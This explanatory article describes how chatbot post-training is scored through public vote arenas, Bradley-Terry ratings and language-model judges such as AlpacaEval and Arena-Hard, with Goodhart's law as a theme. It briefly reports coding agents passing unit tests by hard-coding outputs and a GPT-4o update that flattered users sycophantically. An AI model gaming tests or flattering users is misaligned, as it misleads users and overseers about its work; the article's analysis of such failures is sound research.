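# Human-preference arenas and model judges as targets for post-training research

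## What post-training is and why its results are hard to score

Developers build a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a neural network learns from a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The result, called a base model, only continues text, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by writing more questions in the same style. Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to make the model a useful assistant.

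In *PostTrainBench*, a test of AI agents that do post-training by themselves, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran four small base models and their makers' own post-trained versions through the same seven benchmarks. The base models averaged 7.5% and the post-trained versions 51.1%. One base model scored 8.5% on multiple-choice science questions, where random guessing would average 25%. The base models scored low partly because such models often fail to reply in the form the test requires. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised their average to 18.1%.

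Calculating those percentages requires a way to score the replies. Much of what people want from an assistant cannot be scored exactly, so developers rely on votes from the public or judgments from another language model.

### The main methods

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers collect examples of good replies and continue training the model on them, so that it learns to produce similar replies.

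Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from comparisons instead. People rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings and output a score for any answer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. Direct preference optimisation learns from the same kind of data, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but the engineers' overview *Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. It also saves work by not generating answers during training.

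Developers don't need human preferences when a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which openly documents a post-training recipe, replaced the reward model with a function that checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise.

### One prompt of each kind

A school arithmetic problem might ask how much money a baker has left after selling 14 loaves at £3 each and spending £17 on flour. The answer in the test's answer key is 25. A program sends the problem to the model, finds the final number in the reply, and records a one if it is 25 and a zero if it isn't. It does the same for a thousand other problems, and the score is the share of ones. For code, the program instead runs the model's function against unit tests, which are small checks that a given input produces the right output. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) also mentions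 validators that check whether an output has the required format.

Exact scores can still be wrong. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture by Lambert from a course on post-training, collects the ways this happens. One training set teaches a model to put its answer in a box and another to write "The answer is: 42", and a program that looks for only one of these formats will miss the other. Answer keys also contain errors. A well-known expert benchmark gives oganesson as the rarest noble gas on Earth, though chemists expect it to be a reactive solid and have made only about five atoms of it. Coding agents have passed unit tests by hard-coding the expected outputs. All of these faults can be fixed, because whether an answer is right is a matter of fact that a person can check.

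The test has no answer key for a prompt such as "My sister hasn't answered my messages since our father's funeral. What should I write to her?", so a person or a model judge has to read the reply. A model judge is a language model that grades an answer or chooses the better of two. For the creative-writing prompts in their test, Rank and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each reply with one from a fixed small model, the baseline. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the tested model's answer to the baseline's. The Arena, a public website, similarly asks people to compare two anonymous models and vote.

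Both procedures produce percentages that look alike in a results table. But a score of 1 on the arithmetic test means that the reply matched the answer key, while a 1 on the other test means that a particular reader preferred one letter to another. That preference can only be checked by asking more readers.

OpenAI wants its models to be helpful and accurate, but having people check every answer carefully is expensive. It says this is why it trains reward models, which predict people's preferences at lower cost. A score that stands in for human judgment in this way is called a proxy score.

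### Why pretraining has an easier time

Pretraining researchers have a much better proxy, the loss on text the model has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. Nobody has to read anything to compute it, and it registers even slight changes in probability.

It also falls predictably as models grow. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, work with the standard formula

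$$L(p,d)=\epsilon+\frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}}+\frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters, $d$ is the amount of training data, and researchers fit the remaining constants to their results. The constant $\epsilon$ is a floor that no amount of scale removes. The formula held down to models of 4 million parameters, which train in under an hour on a single graphics processor. A researcher can therefore try out an idea on toy models and form a reasonable expectation about larger ones. There are conditions. The team needed 256 different training configurations at each size to fit the law accurately, and with only four it did not appear at all. Loss also stands in for ability only as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

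Scores on actual tasks are less predictable, even when the scoring is exact. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that task performance followed a clean linear trend in only 39% of cases. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, show how much of this comes from the scoring method. They scored the same benchmarks twice, once by the usual measure, such as the share of correct answers, and once by bits per byte, the negative log probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes. For each measure, they divided the signal (the spread of scores across models) by the noise (the variation in one model's score between checkpoints, which are copies saved during training). With bits per byte, the ratio rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on a set of school arithmetic problems and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a set of short programming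 tasks.

Heineman and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two models with a billion parameters would do better at arithmetic. Accuracy gave the right order 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while bits per byte gave it 77% of the time. The likely reason is that a small model gets nearly every problem wrong, so its accuracy stays near zero, but the probability it assigns to the right answer can still rise.

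But bits per byte needs a right answer, and the letter to the sister has none. One could instead measure the loss on a sample of good letters. *LIMA* (2023), an early study of supervised fine-tuning, tried something close to this. It tracked perplexity, which rises and falls with loss, on 2,000 held-out examples from a question-and-answer site. Perplexity rose as training went on, which is normally a sign of trouble, but the quality of the model's replies improved. ChatGPT graded the replies, so the finding itself relies on a model judge, although the grades agreed with what the developers had seen by eye. The developers ended up choosing checkpoints by hand, using 50 examples.

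Pretraining loss still helps predict results after post-training when a program can check the reward. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that lower pretraining loss strongly predicted better results after reinforcement learning, and predicted results after supervised fine-tuning less tightly. Even with checkable rewards, scores taken midway can mislead. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), the model with the best score after fine-tuning was usually not the one that finished best after reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fit smooth curves to reward as computing power grew, but described the field's methods as "more art than science". Prediction is harder still for a developer who wants better advice or better stories, because a program can't check those.

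### Three ways a score becomes a target

Post-training can optimize a score directly by using reinforcement learning to raise the output of a reward model or a checker. User feedback can also serve as a reward. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward for an April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

A score can also become a target through selection, without any training on it. A developer tries several recipes, each yielding many checkpoints, and keeps the checkpoint that scores highest. According to Lambert, laboratories use benchmark scores to choose the mix of training data, the training settings and the checkpoint they release, and they work to raise their scores on about 50 priority evaluations in this way.

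The remaining route is to collect training examples that resemble a test's prompts, which a developer can do if they know what sort of prompts it contains. This is not necessarily cheating. Two popular mathematics benchmarks come with their own training questions, and Lambert considers it rational to train on those if the laboratory does not use that benchmark to track its progress. It can also happen by accident. The Tülu 3 team found that popular public training sets overlapped with the tests people were using.

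### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) traces that wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. The saying covers several mechanisms, two of which matter most for chatbot scores.

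One is luck. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call it the regressional version and write it as

$$M = G + X$$

where $M$ is the measured score, $G$ the true quality and $X$ random error. Anyone who picks the highest $M$ picks partly for high $G$ and partly for high $X$, so the winner's score overstates its quality. No inexact measure escapes this.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Lambert reports that repeated runs of AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a model judge compares chatbot answers, vary with a standard deviation of 1.24 points. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints of exactly equal quality, with independent and normally distributed errors. The highest of ten such draws lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint will appear to be 1.9 points better than it is. If the checkpoints do differ,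 the expected real part of any lead is

$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_X^2}$$

of the measured lead, where $\sigma_G$ is the spread in true quality and $\sigma_X$ the spread of the error. When the two are equal, half the lead is real. Picking the top scorer is then still the right choice; the developer should just expect less from it. Errors with heavier tails are more dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, then among the top scorers a higher score goes with lower quality.

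Measuring the winner again on fresh prompts or with fresh votes is an easy way to correct for luck, because the error in the first score does not carry over to the second.

Scoring the winner again on new prompts does not fix the other mechanism, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls causal Goodhart. In the paper's example, informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Selecting for its score then yields longer answers that are no better, and the winner does just as well on new prompts because its answers to those are long too. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, separates this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. Here the model has improved at what the reward model measures, even on new prompts, but the measure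 itself is flawed. Overoptimisation means raising a proxy score so far that real quality stalls or falls.

The GPT-4o update was a case of this kind. The new version was so sycophantic that it told a user who felt like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". OpenAI later wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the problem. Before release, its own evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. More such votes would presumably have given the same result.

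### What an automated research loop needs

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work unattended for two days on the training code of a small language model. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which together sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11% (Kahn, 2026, *The Karpathy Loop*). Karpathy concluded that agents could improve any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate".

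A loop of this kind needs a score that costs little each time, which rules out many evaluations. Lambert says a thorough run of a modern evaluation suite for agents can cost more than $100,000, and 700 runs at $100,000 each would cost $70 million.

The loop also needs the score to keep tracking quality while it tries to raise that score. With 700 equally good candidates instead of ten, and the same 1.24 points of noise, the luckiest would look about 3.9 points better than it is. A second measurement would reveal that error, but not that a candidate had won by writing longer or more flattering answers. A loop that tries 700 candidates has many more chances than a human team to come across one that wins this way.

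## How an arena turns human votes into a ranking

The Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS, and a company named Arena now runs it. In June 2026, the company reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes (Arena, 2026). Turning those votes into scores that can rank any two models, even two that voters have never compared directly, requires assumptions that a busy public website does not always satisfy.

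### One vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the site's founding paper, describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt on any subject, and two models answer side by side with their names hidden. The visitor votes for the better answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who can't decide yet can keep chatting with both models. The site collects comparisons instead of scores because so many different people would never apply the same scoring standard.

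The site shows the models' names immediately after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that do not count, and neither do votes from the mode in which visitors pick two named models to compare. The site draws a new pair of models after each vote.

The company then discards some votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a filter that limits the number of copies of the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. A language model flags conversations in which the user tried to find out which model was answering, for instance by asking its name; these make up less than 4%. Since September 2025, another filter has removed people whose votes look statistically arbitrary.

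### From votes to points

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor one number, its strength, and derives every win probability from the difference between two strengths. If models A and B have strengths $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$, the probability that a voter prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_A-\xi_B)}}$$

A logistic regression finds the strengths under which the recorded votes would have been most likely. Adding the same constant to every strength changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and so is the unit. The Arena borrows its scale from chess:

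$$R=1000+\frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\xi \qquad\text{so that}\qquad P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call this rescaling purely cosmetic, but it makes small leads look bigger than they are.

| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Share of votes won |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 to 1 | 51.4% |
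| 50 | 1.33 to 1 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

The table also shows how the regression predicts results for models that have never been paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A leads C by 200, so the regression predicts that A will win 76% of its battles with C.

The formula doesn't account for ties. The Arena originally counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which pulls the models' ratings together. Suppose A wins 50 battles against B, loses 20 and ties 30. If the ties are split, A scores 65% and leads by about 108 rating points. If they are dropped, A has won 50 of 70 battles and leads by 159. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tried older statistical models that predict ties directly, for example by assuming that voters can't tell two chatbots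 apart when their strengths are close enough. The tie rates these models predicted were off by more than 10%. Letting the tendency to tie vary from pair to pair cut the error by a factor of about 100.

Each score has a confidence interval because a different set of voters would have produced a slightly different number. The Arena used to calculate this interval by bootstrapping, redrawing votes at random from the record many times and refitting the regression each time. Since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same answer with far less computing. The interval covers only random variation in which votes were collected, so it would be just as narrow if every voter had the same unusual taste.

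Arena calculates each model's rank spread from the intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the lower end of its own.

### Why a regression replaced the running update

At first the Arena used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts a rating after every game:

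$$R_{\text{new}}=R_{\text{old}}+K\,(S-P)$$

Here $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $P$ is the win probability computed from the old ratings, and $K$ sets the step size. Recent games count for more, which suits chess because players improve and decline.

Elo's game-by-game update suits chatbots less well, because the final rating depends on the order of the games. If a model rated 1000 plays 20 games against opponents fixed at 1000, with $K=32$, it ends near 952 if it wins the first ten and loses the rest, and near 1048 if it loses the first ten and wins the rest. A regression doesn't use the order, so it gives 1000 in both cases.

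LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that announced the change from Elo to regression, reports that the ratings had been unstable. The team tried adjusting $K$, then averaged the ratings over 1,000 random reorderings of the games. The averages were stable, but their confidence intervals were too wide. Elo was also designed for problems the Arena did not have, since the team held the full record of games in one place and most models stay the same after release. The regression left the ranking almost unchanged, so its main benefit was better confidence intervals.

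Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a running score never settles, but it does adapt when conditions change. The regression lost this advantage because it assumes that conditions were the same for a vote cast two years ago as for one cast this morning.

### Which models meet

A new vote is more informative for some pairs of models than for others, so Chiang and colleagues proposed choosing each pair with probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow the confidence interval around its win rate. In a simulation based on real votes, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate all the pairwise win rates to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the scores that determine the leaderboard.

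*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the Arena, found no sign that the site was using the rule. Between January and March 2025, the most heavily sampled models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while those from the small developer Reka never appeared in more than 3.3%. Several of the auditors worked at Cohere, which had submitted its own models and thought the site showed them too rarely.

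Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. Public models typically have equal chances of selection, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". One example in the April 2026 version was extra battles for new and leading models. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles involve only public models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it gets a listed score.

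To correct for uneven pairing, the regression gives less weight to battles between pairs of models that meet often. Arena says this keeps the scores unbiased however it sets the chance of each pairing. The correction also widens the confidence intervals, because it relies more heavily on pairs with few votes.

### Who votes, and on what

Arena voters are self-selected, and Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying the latest models. Their prompts are still varied. When the team sorted them into 600 topics, the largest held only 1% of the total. But the prompts do reflect the voters' interests. Singh and colleagues mention a released sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

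To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge 160 battles again, blind, looking up facts as they went. The crowd agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time; two students agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on another. Crowd voters sometimes overlooked factual errors, which seems to have helped the weaker model. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the crowd's votes against the much smaller Llama-2-13b, but 87% and 89% in the two students' judgments. These win rates correspond to leads of about 254 points from the crowd and about 329 and 370 from the students.

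Singh and colleagues found that prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but fell to 6.2% by January 2025. English made up slightly more than half of prompts by mid-2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*.

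### Where the assumptions strain

The regression assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample of how that model performs. Reweighting can correct for uneven pairing, but it can't correct the bias introduced when a developer tests several private variants and publishes only the highest score, which luck tends to inflate.

It also assumes that one number can describe a model. Chiang and colleagues used a model judge to compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations, which correspond to leads of nearly 600 points and about 23 points. Thirty prompts per topic give only a rough estimate, but the difference is too large to be explained by noise. The lead on the leaderboard is an average over whatever people asked, so it changes when they ask for different things.

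A changing mix of prompts does more harm because the Arena retires models, and retired models don't face the new prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models they tracked had quietly stopped appearing in battles, or nearly so, while the official list of retired models had 47 names. The site had retired 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of models with downloadable weights and 89% of fully open-source models.

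To see how this could affect a ranking, they simulated four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. B had a 90% chance of beating D on one kind and a 20% chance on the other. The first 1,000 battles used mostly the first kind of task, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. When all four models played throughout, the regression ranked them correctly for the whole period. When the team retired D at the halfway point, the regression ranked A and D too low and B and C too high. B kept its early wins over D and did not face D after the shift towards tasks where D was stronger. Reweighting cannot fix this, because there are no later battles with D to give more weight to.

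The simulation used invented win rates, including an extreme swing from 90% to 20%. It shows that retiring models can change the order of those that remain, but not how much retirements have changed the real site's ranking.

LMSYS faced a similar puzzle in 2023, when a retired version of GPT-4 scored 1201 and its replacement scored 1152. LMSYS suspected that the users or their prompts had changed, or that the old version had benefited from never being compared with newer models. People might also have simply preferred the old version. LMSYS brought it back, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes, which makes a real preference more likely. This is a good test, but it only works while the developer still offers the model.

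Retiring models can also break the chain of comparisons. The regression can place two models on one scale only if a path of shared opponents connects them. More exactly, however the models are divided into two groups, each group must have beaten the other at least once. If one group had never lost to the other, widening its lead would always improve the fit, so no finite scores would be best. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models of known strength. The regression recovered the true order when every model could meet every other, but misplaced four of the seven when only certain pairs could meet. They did not show that the Arena's own record has gaps this serious.

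In its reply to the audit, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and its policy now includes a public list of them. Readers can now see which scores come from old battles, but those scores still affect the rest of the ranking.

### What the Arena measures now

Arena had a single chat leaderboard in 2023 but now ranks models separately on text, web development, images, video, search and questions about documents. An Expert board, added in November 2025, uses only the hardest 5.5% of prompts, and eight other boards cover occupational fields such as law and medicine.

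The text votes have changed too. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two random models. It has counted the votes from these battles since May. Their prompts are longer and harder, and more of them involve programming. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. The regression now has a term for each of these biases, much as it has terms for an answer's style.

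Some of the newer boards hardly use votes. The Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks by signs such as whether users download the resulting file, complain or try again. An Alignment Index followed in October and covers failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

These measures depend heavily on how Arena defines them. Its "steerability" score originally recorded whether a model fixed a mistake as soon as the user pointed it out, so a model that made no mistakes received no credit. In September 2026, Arena changed the definition to count every turn it could judge. In October, it replaced its rules for spotting failed computer commands with a model judge, and many models' scores shifted even though the models had not changed.

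### A rival design: SEAL Showdown

The data company Scale AI launched a competing leaderboard in September 2025, described in *SEAL Showdown* (2025). People use an ordinary chat application with whichever model they like, and the application occasionally offers a comparison. They can decline before seeing any answers. If they accept, their current model and a challenger both respond to the latest message with their names hidden, and the conversation continues from the winning answer.

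This makes the comparisons more like everyday use, because people came to get something done rather than to test chatbots. But one of the two models has usually written the earlier part of the conversation, which gives it an advantage. Scale AI adds a term to its regression for that advantage, as the Arena later did for its converted chats. The rest of the calculation is the Bradley-Terry model on a 400-point scale, with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fixed at 1000. At launch, GPT-4.1 was fourth with 1068.5 points, but under the Arena's rank-spread rule its rank could have been anywhere from third to seventh.

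Each user must verify their identity and may hold only one account. People who made fewer than 20 comparisons each supplied 95.3% of the total, so a few enthusiasts could not dominate. The users were not representative of the public, since 88.6% had been to college and their median age was 31. English accounted for 64.8% of prompts and coding for 12.4%. Scale AI promised 30 days' notice before removing a model. It does not give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, and it withholds similar data for 60 days, which makes it harder for developers to train models specifically to rank well.

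The mix of prompts affected one of its more surprising results. Versions of Claude that reason at length before answering did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but did not rank consistently higher overall because most prompts were easy. In a later analysis, Scale Labs rated 50.7% of lawyers' questions about law and 61.2% of medical professionals' questions about medicine as highly difficult. If more lawyers and medical professionals had voted, the same models might well have ranked differently.

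## How a model judge scores a chatbot

An arena is too slow for most post-training work because each model needs a thousand votes or more. Voters also choose the prompts, so two checkpoints rarely get the same ones. A model judge can compare both checkpoints on identical prompts within minutes, for a few dollars.

### From prompts to a win rate

The developer starts with a fixed list of prompts and a stored set of answers from a baseline model. The tested model answers the same prompts. For each prompt, a program then pastes the question and both answers into a judging instruction, which asks the judge to choose the better answer and usually names some criteria, such as accuracy and helpfulness. The program converts each verdict into a number and averages the numbers. In the notation of Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, slightly expanded, the result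 is

$$\text{win rate}(m,b)=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\big(z_m^{(i)},\,z_b^{(i)},\,x_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $N$ prompts, $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the answers of the tested model and the baseline, and $f$ is the verdict. It is 1 if the judge prefers the tested model and 0 if it prefers the baseline. A tie usually counts as one half, as it does in *SP^2DPO* (2026), a study of a preference-training method. Some judges give a probability instead. If the judge puts the tested model's chance of being better at 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7 on four prompts, the win rate is 60%. Exchanging the model and the baseline would turn that into 40%, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

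Model judges often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so the evaluation program either randomises the order of the answers or asks the judge twice, reversing the order the second time.

A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline. AlpacaEval first compared every model with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The *AlpacaEval* documentation lists GPT-4's win rate as 95.3%, which left better models little room to score higher. The developers later made GPT-4 Turbo both the baseline and the judge, and GPT-4's win rate on the same 805 prompts fell to 23.6%.

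### What each benchmark changed

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model could judge chatbot answers. Its benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 either compared two answers or graded a single answer out of ten. When there are many models, grading takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair, since 20 models form 190 pairs. But a judge that reads answers separately may miss a small difference between them, and grades are more likely than pairwise results to shift if developers switch judges.

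GPT-4 also misgraded math problems it could solve by itself, because the answers it was grading misled it. On ten questions, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. That number fell to 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it wrote a solution in a separate call and then used that solution as a reference for grading.

AlpacaEval has 805 single instructions, with no follow-up questions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. The judge compares each model's answers with those of the same baseline instead of grading them, so adding a model takes only 805 comparisons. Since its second version, AlpacaEval has used the judge's probability of preferring an answer instead of only its choice, so a narrow preference of 0.55 no longer counts as a full win.

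Arena-Hard consists of difficult prompts from the Arena. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe the selection in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They started with 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. This selection favours technical work. The topic "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored near the bottom, and a request for help writing to an estranged sister would probably have scored low too.

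The Arena-Hard judge writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the two models' answers and picks one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. It judges each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. The benchmark's own scoring counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight preference as one. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) spaces the five verdicts evenly instead, so two papers can calculate Arena-Hard scores differently.

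The second version of Arena-Hard has 500 hard prompts, about half on coding and half on mathematics, and adds 250 creative-writing prompts. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the baselines as OpenAI's o3-mini for the hard prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the creative-writing prompts.

In rubric grading, the judge checks an answer against a list of criteria instead of comparing it with a baseline answer. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion a positive or negative number of points. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the points earned divided by the most an answer could earn. For example, if a user describes chest pain, the rubric might give 10 points for advising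 an emergency call, 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and minus 8 for recommending a drug without asking about allergies. An answer that advises the call but also recommends the drug without asking about allergies earns 2 of 15 points, or 13%. The developer can see which criteria lowered the score, which a preference alone would not show. Deciding whether an answer meets a criterion still takes judgement, and physicians disagree about it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines this disagreement.

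### Agreeing on a pair and agreeing on a ranking

Developers cite two statistics as evidence that these benchmarks match human judgment. Pair-level agreement is the share of comparisons in which the judge and a person choose the same answer. Ranking correlation measures how closely the benchmark's ranking of models matches the ranking from human votes, usually the Arena's. It is commonly measured with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

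On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs of answers, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and the Arena's was 0.94, and it rose to 0.98 after a correction for answer length.

A judge can be wrong on many pairs and still rank models almost perfectly if its errors are random. Suppose it picks the answer that most people would reject on 30% of pairs, whichever model wrote it. If most people prefer a model's answer to the baseline's on a share $p$ of prompts, the model's expected win rate under the judge is $0.7p+0.3(1-p)$.

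| Model | Share of prompts on which people prefer it | Judge's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 62% |
| B | 65% | 56% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| D | 35% | 44% |
| E | 20% | 38% |

The judge's errors pull every score towards 50% but leave the order unchanged. With 500 prompts, the gap between two models has a standard deviation of about 2.9 points from chance alone, so the judge ranks any two neighbouring models correctly about 98% of the time, even though it misjudges roughly 150 of each model's 500 answers.

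Suppose a researcher has two checkpoints that people prefer to the baseline on 50% and 52% of prompts. The judge's expected scores for them are 50.0% and 50.8%. With the same 500 prompts, the judge will rank the better checkpoint higher only about 61% of the time.

A high ranking correlation can hide this weakness. For $n$ models without ties, Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

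where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Dubois and colleagues calculated their 0.98 from 38 models. Imagine a judge that swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list. It gets 19 close comparisons wrong out of 19, and its correlation is 0.996.

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that benchmarks scored by model judges matched human rankings well in general, but much less well for models of similar strength. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people on individual pairs of answers rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. *JudgeBench* (2024) used pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other contains a plausible mistake. GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging instruction got only 57% of them right.

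Li and colleagues therefore proposed also reporting separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 leading models, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard had similar ranking correlations with the Arena, 0.90 and 0.93, but MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of the pairs, while Arena-Hard separated 87.4%. A benchmark can separate models clearly and still rank them wrongly, so the team also counted how often the benchmark and the Arena both separated a pair with confidence and ranked it in the same order.

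### When the errors are not random

The AlpacaEval developers collected four human verdicts on each of about 650 pairs of answers. GPT-4 matched the majority on 69.2% of them, slightly more often than a single person did (65.7%). A rule that always chose the longer answer matched it on 62.2%. But when the developers ranked nine models, GPT-4's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking, while the length rule's had 0.27. The rule's errors don't cancel out because they always favour models that write at length. The documentation warns that nine models are too few for a reliable correlation, but the gap here is very wide.

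The same thing can happen on a smaller scale between two checkpoints. Suppose the judge in the example still errs on 30% of pairs but is biased toward a habit of one checkpoint. It now rejects that checkpoint's answer 28% of the time when the answer is better than the baseline's, and prefers it 32% of the time when it is worse. If people prefer the checkpoint to the baseline on exactly half the prompts, the judge will score it at 52%. This false gain of 2 points is more than twice the 0.8-point gain from the real improvement, and adding prompts will only make it look more certain.

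Asking the same judge repeatedly does not remove most of its disagreement with people either. In the AlpacaEval data, GPT-4 was more consistent than people were. A single GPT-4 verdict differed from GPT-4's most common verdict on 14.6% of pairs, while a single person's verdict differed from the human majority on 34.3%. But GPT-4's most common verdict still differed from the human majority on 28.4% of pairs.

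A researcher comparing close checkpoints needs to know how often the judge agrees with people on pairs from similar models, and whether its errors tend to favour one model. They also need to know how much the score changes when the judge is rerun on the same answers. Yorke measured this in October 2026 by running the Arena-Hard judge three times on the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, using a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5. Between any two runs, the result (win, loss or tie) changed on an average of 21.2% of prompts.

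Most of these changes cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose verdicts changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards GPT-4.1 mini and 49 towards o3-mini. The net differences were still enough to rank GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models. Yorke chose two closely matched models, and verdicts would probably be steadier for an unequal pair, but checkpoints from one training run are usually closely matched too.

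### Judges in use in 2026

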